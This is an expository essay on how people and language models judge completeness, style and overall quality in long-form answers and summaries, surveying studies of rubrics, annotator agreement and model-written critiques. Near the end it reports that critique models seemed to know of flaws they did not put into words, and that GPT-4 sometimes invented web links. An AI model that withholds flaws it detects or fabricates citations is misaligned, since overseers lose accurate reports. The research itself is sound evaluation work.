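| Completeness | How do copyright and trademark differ? | Copyright covers more than music and lyrics. |
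| References | Why does 1000 Mbps internet only guarantee 900? | The comparison with the weight of posted letters explains nothing. |

The objection about copyright fails on the simpler of the two claims, because the writer explains later in the answer that copyright can also cover an image, such as an album cover. The expert may also have wanted books and films, but that is a complaint about how many examples the answer needs.

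Another expert objected to an answer about the pros and cons of buying a house with a mortgage or with cash. According to the expert, the answer gave the advantages of each but none of the disadvantages, such as the interest on a mortgage or the risk of losing the house. The question asked for both, so the answer can be checked against it. The answer did say that cash buyers save on interest, which implies that borrowers pay it. But it neither stated nor implied the risk of losing the house, so that part of the objection is much stronger.

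An omission has no location in the text. Annotators could mark a passage that needed more detail or label the whole answer incomplete, and they had to supply the missing information, which gives other people something to look for. But they also used the completeness label for other kinds of flaws. One expert used it to dispute a claim that artificial ingredients in diet drinks harm health, which is a factual objection. Another applied it to an answer that describes a collision first as having no energy loss and then as losing kinetic energy, which is closer to an apparent self-contradiction.

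Sachdeva and colleagues scored the answers by the share of sentences, or of references, that contained no error of a given type. Human and GPT-4 answers both scored high on factuality and relevance, and lowest on completeness and references. Completeness scores were low partly because the annotators were specialists who had to name details that the answer should have included, and a specialist can nearly always think of another one. GPT-4, however, had been prompted to write an explanation that laypeople could follow, at about the length of the human answer, and the answers averaged around 100 words.

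The low scores for references are harder to interpret because the category covers links, examples and analogies. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links, which a citation check can expose. The expert who disliked the comparison with posted letters was judging an explanation. The comparison was meant to show that addressing information takes up part of an internet connection's capacity, just as an envelope adds to the weight of a letter, and some readers would find it helpful. Because one score covers both kinds of problem, a developer can't tell from it whether to fix the links or the explanations.

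Sachdeva and colleagues used about 15 percent of the questions to measure how much experts agreed on which answer was better overall. They did not report agreement for the five categories.

| Field | Experts' choices that favoured GPT-4 | Agreement on the better answer (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 67% | 0.01 |
| Chemistry | 78% | 0.20 |
| Economics | 86% | 0.31 |
| Biology | 75% | 0.36 |
| History | 91% | 0.52 |
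| Technology | 84% | 0.53 |
| Law | 84% | 0.59 |
| Average | 81% | 0.36 |

One-sided choices tend to lower alpha, but this doesn't explain the result for physics, where the choices were the most evenly divided. The small sample might explain it, because 15 percent of the physics questions is only about 14 questions. These figures are also a poor measure of agreement about omissions, since two experts can find the same gaps and weigh them differently against other qualities.

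In a later test in the same study, three annotators compared original answers with versions that a model had revised to be more complete. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on which answer was more comprehensive and 0.31 on which they preferred. Readers can see which of two answers covers more without deciding how much coverage is enough, and the revisions probably made the difference obvious.

### Letting several writers decide

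Researchers can work out what a summary should contain by looking at what people include when they write one, instead of asking annotators. The Pyramid method, from the early 2000s, starts with several human summaries of the same document. Annotators divide these into content units, each expressing one piece of information, and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it.

Suppose four people summarize the Mill Street item. All four report the closure, three the sale, two the vote and two the fall in visits. A new summary that reports only the closure and the fall in visits earns 4 + 2 = 6 points. The best possible summary with two units would report the closure and the sale and earn 4 + 3 = 7, so the new one scores 6/7, or 0.86. It loses a point because it includes the fall in visits instead of the sale, which more writers considered important.

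Annotators then only have to decide whether a unit is present, which is easier than deciding how important it is. Its weight comes from how many of the four writers included it, which at least shows how widely they agree. But four other people might produce different weights, particularly if their instructions named a different reader. A fact that only one person in four would include may also be the one the neighbours most need.

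Later researchers split the material further, into atomic content units that each state a single fact. This makes it easier to judge whether a unit is present, because a single fact can't be partly missing. But if all the units come from one reference summary, one writer's choice of content again becomes the standard for every summary.

### A list of required answers

Some questions determine what a complete answer must include. A complete answer to "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" should name two people, because a revolution replaced one ruler with another that year. *ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) collects 6,316 ambiguous questions like this one. Each comes with more precise questions and their short answers, taken from an earlier data set. A long answer is complete if it contains every short answer in a suitable context.

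In a blind evaluation of 45 questions, people who wrote answers with the list of required items in front of them covered 94 percent of the items, while people who had to do their own research covered 53 percent. The second group had less training for the task and may have overlooked some readings of the question, but they may also have decided that some weren't worth mentioning.

One of the questions is when "under God" became part of the American Pledge of Allegiance. The list has five readings and three different dates:

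- 12 February 1948, when a lawyer recited the new wording at a society meeting in Chicago (two readings)
- 30 April 1951, when the board of the Knights of Columbus adopted a resolution to add the words (one reading)
- 14 June 1954, when the change became law (two readings)

An answer that gives only the date of the law covers two of the five readings and scores 40 percent, though it probably gives most people the information they wanted.

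Compiling the lists required decisions. For a question about who won the mayoral race in St. Petersburg, Florida, the list covers 2009, 2013 and 2017 but no earlier election, although the passages shown with the question mention a former mayor who isn't on it. Stelmakh and colleagues excluded 417 questions with more than six readings because one coherent answer might not be able to cover them all, and another 474 because annotators had doubts about the lists. ASQA therefore shows that completeness can be checked for questions with a short, accepted set of answers. A typical question from the Reddit forum, "How can different animals perceive different colours?", has no such set.

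A list of required items also does nothing to discourage excess detail. One system in the study simply returned the top Wikipedia passage that it retrieved. These passages averaged 197 words and covered 36 percent of the required items. A model that wrote 63-word answers from the same passages covered only 26 percent, yet evaluators liked its answers slightly better overall. To account for length, Stelmakh and colleagues combined coverage with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with human answers:

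overall score = √(coverage × ROUGE-L)

To measure coverage for this formula, a model tries to answer each precise question from the text, which gives lower figures than the human ones. The passages score √(25.8 × 30.5) = 28.1 and the short answers √(21.2 × 40.3) = 29.2, which matches the evaluators' order. The formula penalizes extra words because the human answers were short, so the people who wrote those answers also determined how much detail is too much.

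### Marking against a rubric

A rubric extends the checklist to questions without a fixed set of answers. The criteria often have weights, and the score is the weight of those that the text meets divided by the total. Consider this summary of the Mill Street item: "The council voted 7 to 4 to close the Mill Street library. Visits had fallen to 22,000." Two editors might write these rubrics for it:

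| Criterion | Weight for a neighbour | Weight for a campaigner | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the decision to close the library | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Gives the vote as 7 to 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Mentions the planned sale | 3 | 1 | No |
| Reports the fall in visits | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Score | 5/8 | 7/8 | |

A rubric makes marking objective, since every competent marker would give the same score with it. This agreement is easy to reach because the editors already made the difficult decision when they chose the criteria and weights. That choice is still as much a matter of judgment as it was without the rubric.

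Marking against a rubric is only partly objective, contrary to what the objection assumes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with 65 questions about AI research and 931 yes-or-no criteria, which AI researchers had written and weighted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash separately marked reports from three research agents against these criteria.

| Importance of the criterion | Raw agreement | Kappa |
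|---|---|---|
| Optional | 74% | 0.48 |
| Supporting | 81% | 0.57 |
| Core | 81% | 0.53 |

These figures measure agreement on whether a report covers a point, since the researchers had already decided which points it should cover. In three quarters of the disagreements, Gemini accepted a report that Claude rejected, which suggests that the two models applied different thresholds for what counts as covering a point. As a result, the two models ranked the three agents in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions, while random guessing would match on about 11.

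Core criteria were not much easier to mark than optional ones. For the highest-scoring agent, raw agreement was slightly higher for core criteria (77 percent) than for optional ones (73 percent), but kappa was lower (0.31 compared with 0.42). The lower kappa doesn't show that important content is harder to recognize, because a strong report probably meets most core criteria, and kappa tends to fall when most verdicts are the same.

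The wording of a criterion can affect agreement between graders more than its importance does. In the same paper, Gemini marked chemistry students' answers against criteria that teaching assistants had already applied. It agreed with the assistants on 97 percent of answers when the criterion was whether the student said that a particular electron experiences a higher core charge. When the criterion was whether the student "partially explains" a relationship between two kinds of energy, it agreed on only 16 percent. The rubric gave two points for a full explanation and one for a partial explanation, so the assistants probably never ticked both. Gemini judged each criterion separately and could reasonably decide that a full explanation also contains a partial one. A note in the rubric saying that only one of the two can apply would probably remove most of the disagreement.

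People also disagree when they apply fixed criteria. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors independently marked student writing, including research proposals, against dozens of criteria. Their average alpha was 0.20, and agreement was lowest on criteria about content, such as motivation and method. The physicians who applied HealthBench's criteria disagreed in more than a fifth of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas found a rate of 30 percent for criteria about asking the user for missing information. Evaluative wording made disagreement slightly more likely, but such wording and the length of the criteria and answers together explained only about 1 percent of the variation. Better wording therefore helps with criteria like the chemistry example, but it won't settle every judgment about coverage.

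### Choosing the criteria

The other half of the objection, that choosing criteria remains a judgment, has strong support. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) studies computer code, but its design isolates the effect of this choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three rubrics for each task from identical instructions, and a judge marked 400 pieces of code five times with each rubric. Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated markings with the same rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020), so a developer who checks reliability by repeating the marking with one rubric would miss most of the variation. On average, the three sets of rubrics were about equally good at telling correct code from incorrect code, but they often differed on individual tasks.

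Evaluators who choose their own criteria also agree less. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), scores from models that each wrote their own rubric had an average correlation of about 0.24, which rose to about 0.62 when the rubrics shared a common structure. The paper interprets the low figure as a sign that the models had built different but valid standards, but it could also mean that some of the rubrics were bad. Better evidence for the first explanation is that giving the models more knowledge of a subject increased their agreement in education and academic writing, where conventions are well established, and reduced it in literature.

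However, a choice can require judgment without being arbitrary. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, experts wrote the criteria and other experts reviewed them, accepting 93.9 percent. This is encouraging, but accepting a sensible criterion is easier than thinking of one, and reviewers who look at criteria one at a time may not notice what the rubric lacks.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, show how easily that can happen. They damaged good rubrics in known ways and measured the effect on several indicators of quality. One indicator, the content validity ratio, dates from 1975 and compares the number of experts who call an item essential (n) with half of the panel (N/2):

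content validity ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

If four out of five editors consider the library sale essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5 = 0.6. It is 1 when everyone considers an item essential, 0 when half the panel does, and −1 when nobody does. When Aich and colleagues deleted half of a rubric's criteria, the average ratio of the remaining criteria did not drop much. A rubric can therefore omit half of what matters even if every criterion it includes is essential.

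Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts gave more weight to less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5 simulated the panel that decided what was essential, so the result shows that the model's judgments differed from the experts', but not which were right. With a panel of real experts, the ratio would be a good test of whether experts agree about an omission.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more convincing evidence that people share standards. It contains 1,147 requests, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. Two annotators independently wrote criteria from the request alone, without seeing the answers. Some of these criteria were implicit, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer merged the two lists and kept only the criteria on which they agreed.

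Seven models then judged which answer was better. They matched the human preference in 47 to 60 percent of cases with criteria they had written themselves, and in 73 to 85 percent with the human criteria. The human criteria could hardly have predicted other people's preferences so well if they were matters of personal taste, so the result shows that people share some criteria. It doesn't show how much of a typical rubric these make up, because the reviewer had removed whatever the annotators disagreed about.

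### How close models come to expert standards

The same study compared the generated criteria with the human ones. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26 to 54 percent of the human criteria, and the most successful started from general criteria that people had written. Between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too harsh, because the human lists were deliberately short and an unmatched criterion might still be reasonable.

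Some differences between the human and generated rubrics reverse the verdict on an answer. One user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric requires the answer to ask for the rate and not calculate from a guess, while the generated rubric rewards a correct calculation. An answer that only asks for the rate is therefore complete under the human rubric but lacks its main content under the generated one. The human rubric seems closer to what a careful adviser would do, but a calculation that clearly states an assumed rate might also satisfy many users.

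A bad rubric can be worse than none. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, by then an old model, choose the better of two answers to difficult questions.

| Rubric | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% |
| Refined by splitting broad criteria and removing bad ones | 73.3% |

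Part of the refinement removes any criterion that favours a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This is a sensible way to catch criteria that reward the wrong things, but it assumes that the strong model's answers are better. When an answer is incomplete, the method relies on that assumption instead of deciding what readers need.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter and also searches for missing criteria. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric, and a second model, which sees only the task and that answer, lists what a good answer would still need. The resulting rankings agree with those from expert-written rubrics 9 percent better than the rankings from the best competing method. The search can find gaps that checking the criteria one by one would miss, but the second model still has to decide which of the things missing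 from the answer should have been there, which was the original question.

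## Style and overall quality

Many complaints about a text concern how it is written rather than the content a rubric can list. Readers object to its tone (the attitude it conveys), word choice, amount of detail, reading difficulty, or lack of originality. They also judge its overall quality, usually by choosing the better of two texts. People are most likely to dispute these judgments.

### What a program can count

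A few matters of style can be checked decisively. The Mill Street summary is 41 words long, so it breaks a 40-word limit. Software can also find repeated phrases and many grammatical mistakes. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) scored the grammar of long answers with LanguageTool, an automatic proofreader.

A program that finds a phrase three times can't determine whether the repetition is a flaw, since a speechwriter may have intended it. Readability formulas have a similar limit. The Gunning fog index estimates difficulty from sentence length and the share of long words, so a short sentence of short words gets a good score even if its pronouns are unclear.

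Flaws in wording that break no rule are even harder to verify. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired professional writers to edit machine-written paragraphs. One writer wanted "amplified" instead of "seemed to amplify", but conceded that the original was only inelegant, not technically wrong.

### A heartbreaking day

The Mill Street summary ends with "It was a heartbreaking day for readers." Annotators following a strict rule would mark this as an unsupported addition, but if the rule exempts opinions, they still have to decide whether the tone is a flaw.

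More evidence, such as interviews with the library's users, would help a little. If none of them minded the closure, the sentence would be false. If most of them had cried, it would be true, but an editor could still find it too emotional for a news summary.

More expertise would produce agreement within a profession. News editors would probably cut the sentence, while people who write appeals for charities might keep it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) found a split of this kind in literary writing. In the study, AI models and writers from master's programmes in creative writing (MFAs) imitated famous authors in passages of up to 450 words. In blind comparisons, 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 other college-educated readers chose the better-written passage. The first two percentages in the table follow from the study's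 odds ratios.

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI passage when models had only instructions and examples | about 27% | about 57% |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Chose the AI passage when ChatGPT had also trained on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

The trained readers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, so they evidently share a standard. But in the first comparison the two groups preferred opposite sides, and it is hard to say what the general readers got wrong. They might have missed clichés that a trained reader would notice, or seen them and not minded. The trained readers had also written the human passages (nobody judged their own), so their standard may partly come from their writing programmes.

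A clearer brief would do the most to end the disagreement. The sentence about the heartbreaking day is an error that anyone can verify if a news desk allows emotional language only in quotations, but it may be what a campaign group wants in a summary meant to move its members.

Originality is harder to specify. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu told their models to be original and avoid clichés, but 17 percent of the writers' edits still removed clichés. A count can help by showing how common a phrase is. The word "unspoken", for example, appeared in about 15 percent of the machine-written paragraphs. But a reader who sees only one of those paragraphs has no reason to object to the word, and there is no agreed frequency at which a phrase becomes a cliché.

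### What professional writers mark

In the editing study, eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and labelled the problems in their own words, which produced about 50 labels. The researchers merged these into seven categories: cliché, unnecessary exposition, purple prose (overly ornate writing), poor sentence structure, lack of detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tense. Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs and chose "other" only ten times.

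The list covers what writers object to, but writers apply it differently. When three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, the overlap between the passages they marked averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.23 when the category also had to match. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two called it a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition, and the categories overlap enough for both labels to be right. One writer shortened the phrase, one replaced it with a different image, and one deleted it.

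Writers also ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing their origin: the original, one edited by a writer, and one edited by a model. The writer's version came first 65 percent of the time and the original came last 60 percent of the time, so the writers' edits clearly improved the text in general. Agreement among the three judges of each paragraph, measured by Kendall's W on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.505. This seems weaker than "moderate", as the researchers describe it, because three people ranking at random would average 0.33. A W of 0.505 corresponds to an average correlation of only about 0.26 between two judges' rankings, so one judge's ranking is a poor predictor of another's.

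Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, studied how people judge whether a text is "slop", a popular term for poor writing that seems to come from AI. They asked 19 people who work with language, such as journalists and linguists, to define the term, and reduced the replies to seven categories. Three professional copy-editors then annotated news articles and short answers. Between 64 and 80 percent of the passages that one editor marked in the articles overlapped with another's, although this measure doesn't correct for chance. Before marking any passages, each editor also judged whether the text as a whole was slop. The kappas for these judgments were −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, about what guessing would give.

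Shaib and colleagues also report AC1 for the separate categories. AC1 is another chance-corrected score, and it is less sensitive than kappa to how common a label is.

| Category | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Density (substance relative to length) | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Tone | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Structure (repetition and stock sentence patterns) | 0.13 | 0.15 |

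Low agreement on tone is weak evidence that tone is contested. Tone has the lowest kappa, but structure has the lowest AC1, even though it includes repetition, which a program can count. The editors also used the categories at different rates, so some of the low scores may reflect how much each editor marked.

### Choosing the better of two answers

The best-known study of overall verdicts on long answers is *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023). Thirteen hired experts with degrees in seven fields compared pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums. Each pair contained a popular human answer and either a less popular human answer or one from a GPT-3 model that is now obsolete. The experts chose the better answer and justified the choice in a paragraph, which took 15 to 30 minutes per question. They made 260 judgments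 of 140 pairs.

| Field | Experts | Agreement (kappa) | Preferred the model to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 0.40 | 90% |
| Physics | 2 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Biology | 3 | 0.52 | 53% |
| History | 3 | 0.65 | 24% |
| Law | 1 | – | 90% |
| Technology | 1 | – | 60% |
| Chemistry | 1 | – | 50% |

Differences between fields are less informative than they look because each field had only 20 questions. If choices divide evenly, two experts get a kappa of 0.50 when they agree on 15 of 20 pairs and 0.40 when they agree on 14. The agreement is still higher than the HaluQuestQA average of 0.36 for the same kind of choice.

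Xu and colleagues analysed 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 by crowdworkers from an earlier project, WebGPT, to find out what the experts cared about. They identified nine aspects: factuality, completeness, relevance, ease of understanding, structure, grammar, use of examples, specificity and conciseness. Experts mentioned factuality in 36 justifications and crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 crowdworkers. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail, which they could judge without knowing the subject.

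The experts and crowdworkers judged different questions, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, so they had more room to mention each aspect. But length can't explain why the crowdworkers cited conciseness more often. In both groups, ease of understanding decided the choice more often than any other aspect, so even the experts relied heavily on a quality that depends on the reader.

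### Different weights or missed errors

Xu and colleagues argue that experts can disagree without any of them having failed. A long answer has many qualities, some of which compete, such as completeness and conciseness. Experts who agree about every quality can still prefer different answers because they weigh the qualities differently. For example, two physicists might both give answer A 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for ease of reading, and give answer B 6 and 9. If one cares mostly about accuracy and the other mostly about ease of reading, they will prefer different answers.

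| Weights | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.7, ease 0.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Accuracy 0.3, ease 0.7 | 6.2 | 8.1 |

The first physicist prefers A and the second prefers B, and neither has made a mistake. Xu and colleagues conclude that a single overall score is not meaningful and that evaluators should score the aspects separately.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that the experts agree about the separate qualities, and they may not, because one of them may have missed an error. In the paper's main example, two physicists compared explanations of how a loudspeaker plays several frequencies at once, one of which used colliding ocean waves as an analogy. The first rejected it as inaccurate because ocean waves are transverse and sound waves are longitudinal. The second preferred it because it was easy to picture. The example doesn't show whether the second expert knew the difference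 and thought it harmless, or never thought of it.

The first expert may also have been wrong. The answer used the waves to show how two patterns combine, which works the same way for both kinds of wave. Ocean waves are not purely transverse either, since the water near the surface moves in circles. If the first expert was wrong, the experts disagreed about whether there was an error at all, and they could settle that by checking a textbook.

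In another example, two biologists chose the same one of two answers about how sperm cells form. One wrote that both answers gave almost the same information, while the other wrote that the rejected answer lacked detail. They count as agreeing, although they disagreed about what the answers contained.

Readers do miss errors when they compare texts. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people who rated an AI essay at least as highly as a human one had mistaken its fabricated evidence for real research, while people who preferred the human essay had dismissed sound reasoning in the AI essay as illogical. Xu's experts were less likely to make such mistakes because they had instructions to look for false statements and quote them. A second round like the one in *VariErr NLI* would help distinguish the two explanations. If the second physicist still preferred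 the ocean waves after reading the first one's objection, the weights would be the more likely explanation.

In *LFQA-E*, Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) instead blame the task, arguing that evaluation without clear criteria is unreliable. They criticize Xu and colleagues for giving the experts no reference answer. Their own annotators compared two answers with an expert-approved reference, counted the key points each one covered, and could declare a tie. Their kappa was about 0.65, even though the researchers had chosen answers of similar quality. This equals the best field in the earlier study, but the annotators had trained until they reached 90 percent consistency on a sample, and they had an easier question to answer. Fan and colleagues left style out because nearly all the answers were fluent, so their annotators agreed about content without having to judge the part that depends on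 taste.

### Predicting which answer people prefer

People weigh the aspects similarly enough that one formula can predict many of their choices. Jahan and colleagues collected 1.3 million preferences between long answers and scored a sample of the answers on nine qualities much like those in Xu's list. They fitted a logistic regression, which gives each quality a weight and adds up the weighted differences between the two answers. It predicted the preferred answer 68 percent of the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, used as judges that read both answers and chose directly, were right 68 to 69 percent of the time.

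This result is weaker evidence for simple methods than it seems, because a language model supplied the scores for coherence, completeness, relevance and fluency. It shows that adding up a model's separate ratings works about as well as asking a model for an overall verdict. Length alone can also predict preferences fairly well. In the study by Xu and colleagues, always choosing the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68 percent of the time.

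Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest positive weights, while factuality had only 0.05. Most of the sampled preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where a later comment with a higher score counts as the preferred one. Voters may not have noticed factual errors, so the low weight doesn't show that they would tolerate errors they did notice. Relevance had a negative weight (−0.31), which Jahan and colleagues attribute to wordy answers that score well on relevance but that readers dislike. The negative weight could also arise because relevance overlaps with completeness and coherence, in which case the separate weights mean little.

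### Noise or variation

For decades, researchers treated disagreement between annotators as noise. They assumed each item had one correct label and took a majority vote to remove mistakes. If three annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. The method fails when there is no correct label. If 60 percent of readers dislike "heartbreaking" and 40 percent like it, a large enough panel will almost always reject the word, and the published label won't show that 40 percent liked it.

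In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue for recording the variation in annotators' labels. They distinguish annotation errors, such as misread instructions, from legitimate differences in judgment, which they believe researchers should preserve for their own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for an end in itself). They recommend publishing every annotator's label and choosing annotators who represent the people a system will serve.

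Their main evidence comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which examined two collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. Annotators disagreed on 39 percent of the pairs in one collection and 24 percent in the other. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes of disagreement to each.

| Cause | First collection | Second collection |
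|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and got answers of 356 and 53 words. That difference in length could easily lead people to disagree, but the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and did not ask the annotators. Factual errors are harder to notice than differences in length, so they may cause more of the disagreements than the table suggests.

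Another way to separate noise from variation is to ask the same person twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with probability *p*. Two reports match if both are right or both are wrong:

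p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.8

Two people with identical tastes would then also agree only 68 percent of the time, and four such people would all agree on 41 percent of pairs (0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴). In the first collection in *Diverging Preferences*, which had four annotators per pair, disagreement was less frequent than that. The tasks differ, and the calculation ignores ties, but it shows that frequent disagreement is not in itself evidence of different tastes.

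People can also be inconsistent for reasons other than carelessness. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who prefers one sentence to a second and the second to a third because of their grammar, then prefers the third to the first because it is more fluent. The annotator has changed how much weight to give grammar and fluency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which one person's two scores for the same answer differed. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model got 87 and then 54. The paper attributes about a third of these cases to preferences that people formed on the spot, and only one case to a change in a genuine preference. Recording people's verdict on an answer preserves very little if they have no settled opinion about it.

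*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) analysed labels for whether one sentence follows from another and found that annotators had consistent individual tendencies that random mistakes could not explain. Style probably leaves more room for such tendencies than logic does, but the study didn't test this.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to divide a model's errors between the model and the task. If people mislabel 20 percent of essays and a model mislabels 30 percent, the method attributes 20/(20 + 30), or 40 percent, of the model's errors to the task. The formula is somewhat arbitrary, since it attributes half of the errors to the model even when people make the same ones. It also requires a correct label for every essay, so it can't be used where people disagree about whether a correct label exists.

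*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) avoids classifying disagreement in advance as noise or variation, which seems wise for style. Once researchers have collected every annotator's label and reason, keeping them takes little effort, and anyone can still calculate a majority later. If researchers keep only the majority, the individual labels are lost. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* points to courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions with it. A news desk could likewise cut the word "heartbreaking" and note that two of its five editors would have kept it.

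## How well models find and explain each kind of flaw

In many of these studies, readers missed errors but acknowledged them once someone pointed them out. Language models can point out errors by writing critiques, which state that a text has a particular flaw and usually give its location and a reason. A person then decides whether the critique is right, and how much work this takes depends on the kind of flaw.

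### Critiques of the library summary

| Critique | What the reader must do to accept or reject it |
|---|---|
| The summary says "8 to 3", but the article says "7 to 4". | Find both figures and check that they describe the same vote. |
| Eight councillors back closure in the first sentence and only four in the second. | Compare two sentences of the summary, without opening the article. |
| The summary blames falling visits for the shorter hours, but Adams blamed the shorter hours for the falling visits. | Compare the two sentences, then decide whether Adams's opinion counts as the article's account. |
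| Nothing in the article says that every country bans asbestos. | Read the whole article and find no support. |
| Some countries still permit asbestos. | Look up the law in one of them. |
| The summary leaves out the sale of the building. | Confirm that the sale is missing, then decide whether readers needed it. |
| "Heartbreaking" is too emotional for a news summary. | Find the word, then agree or disagree about the tone. |

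The first two critiques take seconds to check because they contain their own evidence. The fifth would be nearly as quick to check if the model named a country and linked to its law, since one counterexample refutes a claim about every country.

Wrong critiques also differ in how easily a reader can check them. If a model wrote that the article gives the vote as 9 to 2, the reader could look for that figure, fail to find it and reject the critique. If the model wrote that the summary should have opened with the fall in visits, the reader could confirm that it didn't, but that wouldn't settle whether it should have. A reader with no firm opinion could only trust the model or ignore it.

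### An early experiment

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to criticize topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a passage. One task was to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king. The model's answer described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned a video game, because the king turns out to be Steve from *Minecraft*. This critique concerns an omission, but it is easy to accept because the summary was supposed to cover the setting.

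The researchers sorted critiques into four categories: coverage (relevant information is missing), accuracy (information is wrong), coherence (the summary is confusing or badly written) and other. They also tried having annotators highlight evidence, in the passage for coverage critiques but only in the summary for accuracy critiques. Annotators could call a statement wrong without marking the text in the passage that showed the error.

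In the main experiment, annotators wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight model-written critiques that they could adopt or edit. The assisted annotators produced about 50 percent more critiques. Most of the increase came from critiques about coverage and minor flaws, while accuracy critiques increased modestly.

A longer list of critiques is useful only if the critiques are good. To test their quality, Saunders and colleagues included summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. The writers then checked whether other annotators had found that flaw and judged whether each critique was valid.

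| | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Average number of valid critiques | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The first row is the best evidence that the critiques helped, because the hidden flaw existed regardless of what the annotators thought of the summary. The second row depends on the opinion of one person, who had written the summary. That row also combines all the categories, so it doesn't show whether accuracy critiques held up better than coverage critiques.

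The method assumes that judging a critique is easier than judging the text. But annotators who ranked critiques by helpfulness agreed about 75 percent of the time, no more than when they compared the summaries themselves. This is weaker evidence against the assumption than it seems, because people who accept both critiques can still disagree about which flaw matters more.

### Flaws that the models did not voice

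The same models could also classify a summary as flawed or not. Saunders and colleagues compared these classifications with the critiques by using each to choose between two summaries. In one method, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model critiqued both summaries, people judged how severe each valid critique was, and the researchers kept the summary with the milder critique.

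Choosing summaries by the yes-or-no verdicts gave better results than choosing them by the critiques, and the gap didn't close as models got larger. The researchers concluded that the models might have relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into words. They also suggested that the verdicts might reflect a writing style associated with poor answers rather than any particular flaw.

The results on artificial tasks were mixed. Critiques did better than verdicts on adding six-digit numbers and on reading-comprehension questions, where a critique names the wrong digit or answer. They did worse on logic puzzles, although a critique there names one unsatisfied condition that anybody can check. So a flaw can be easy to verify but hard for a model to point out. These models are obsolete, and newer ones may have a smaller gap or none.

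### What newer models report and what they leave out

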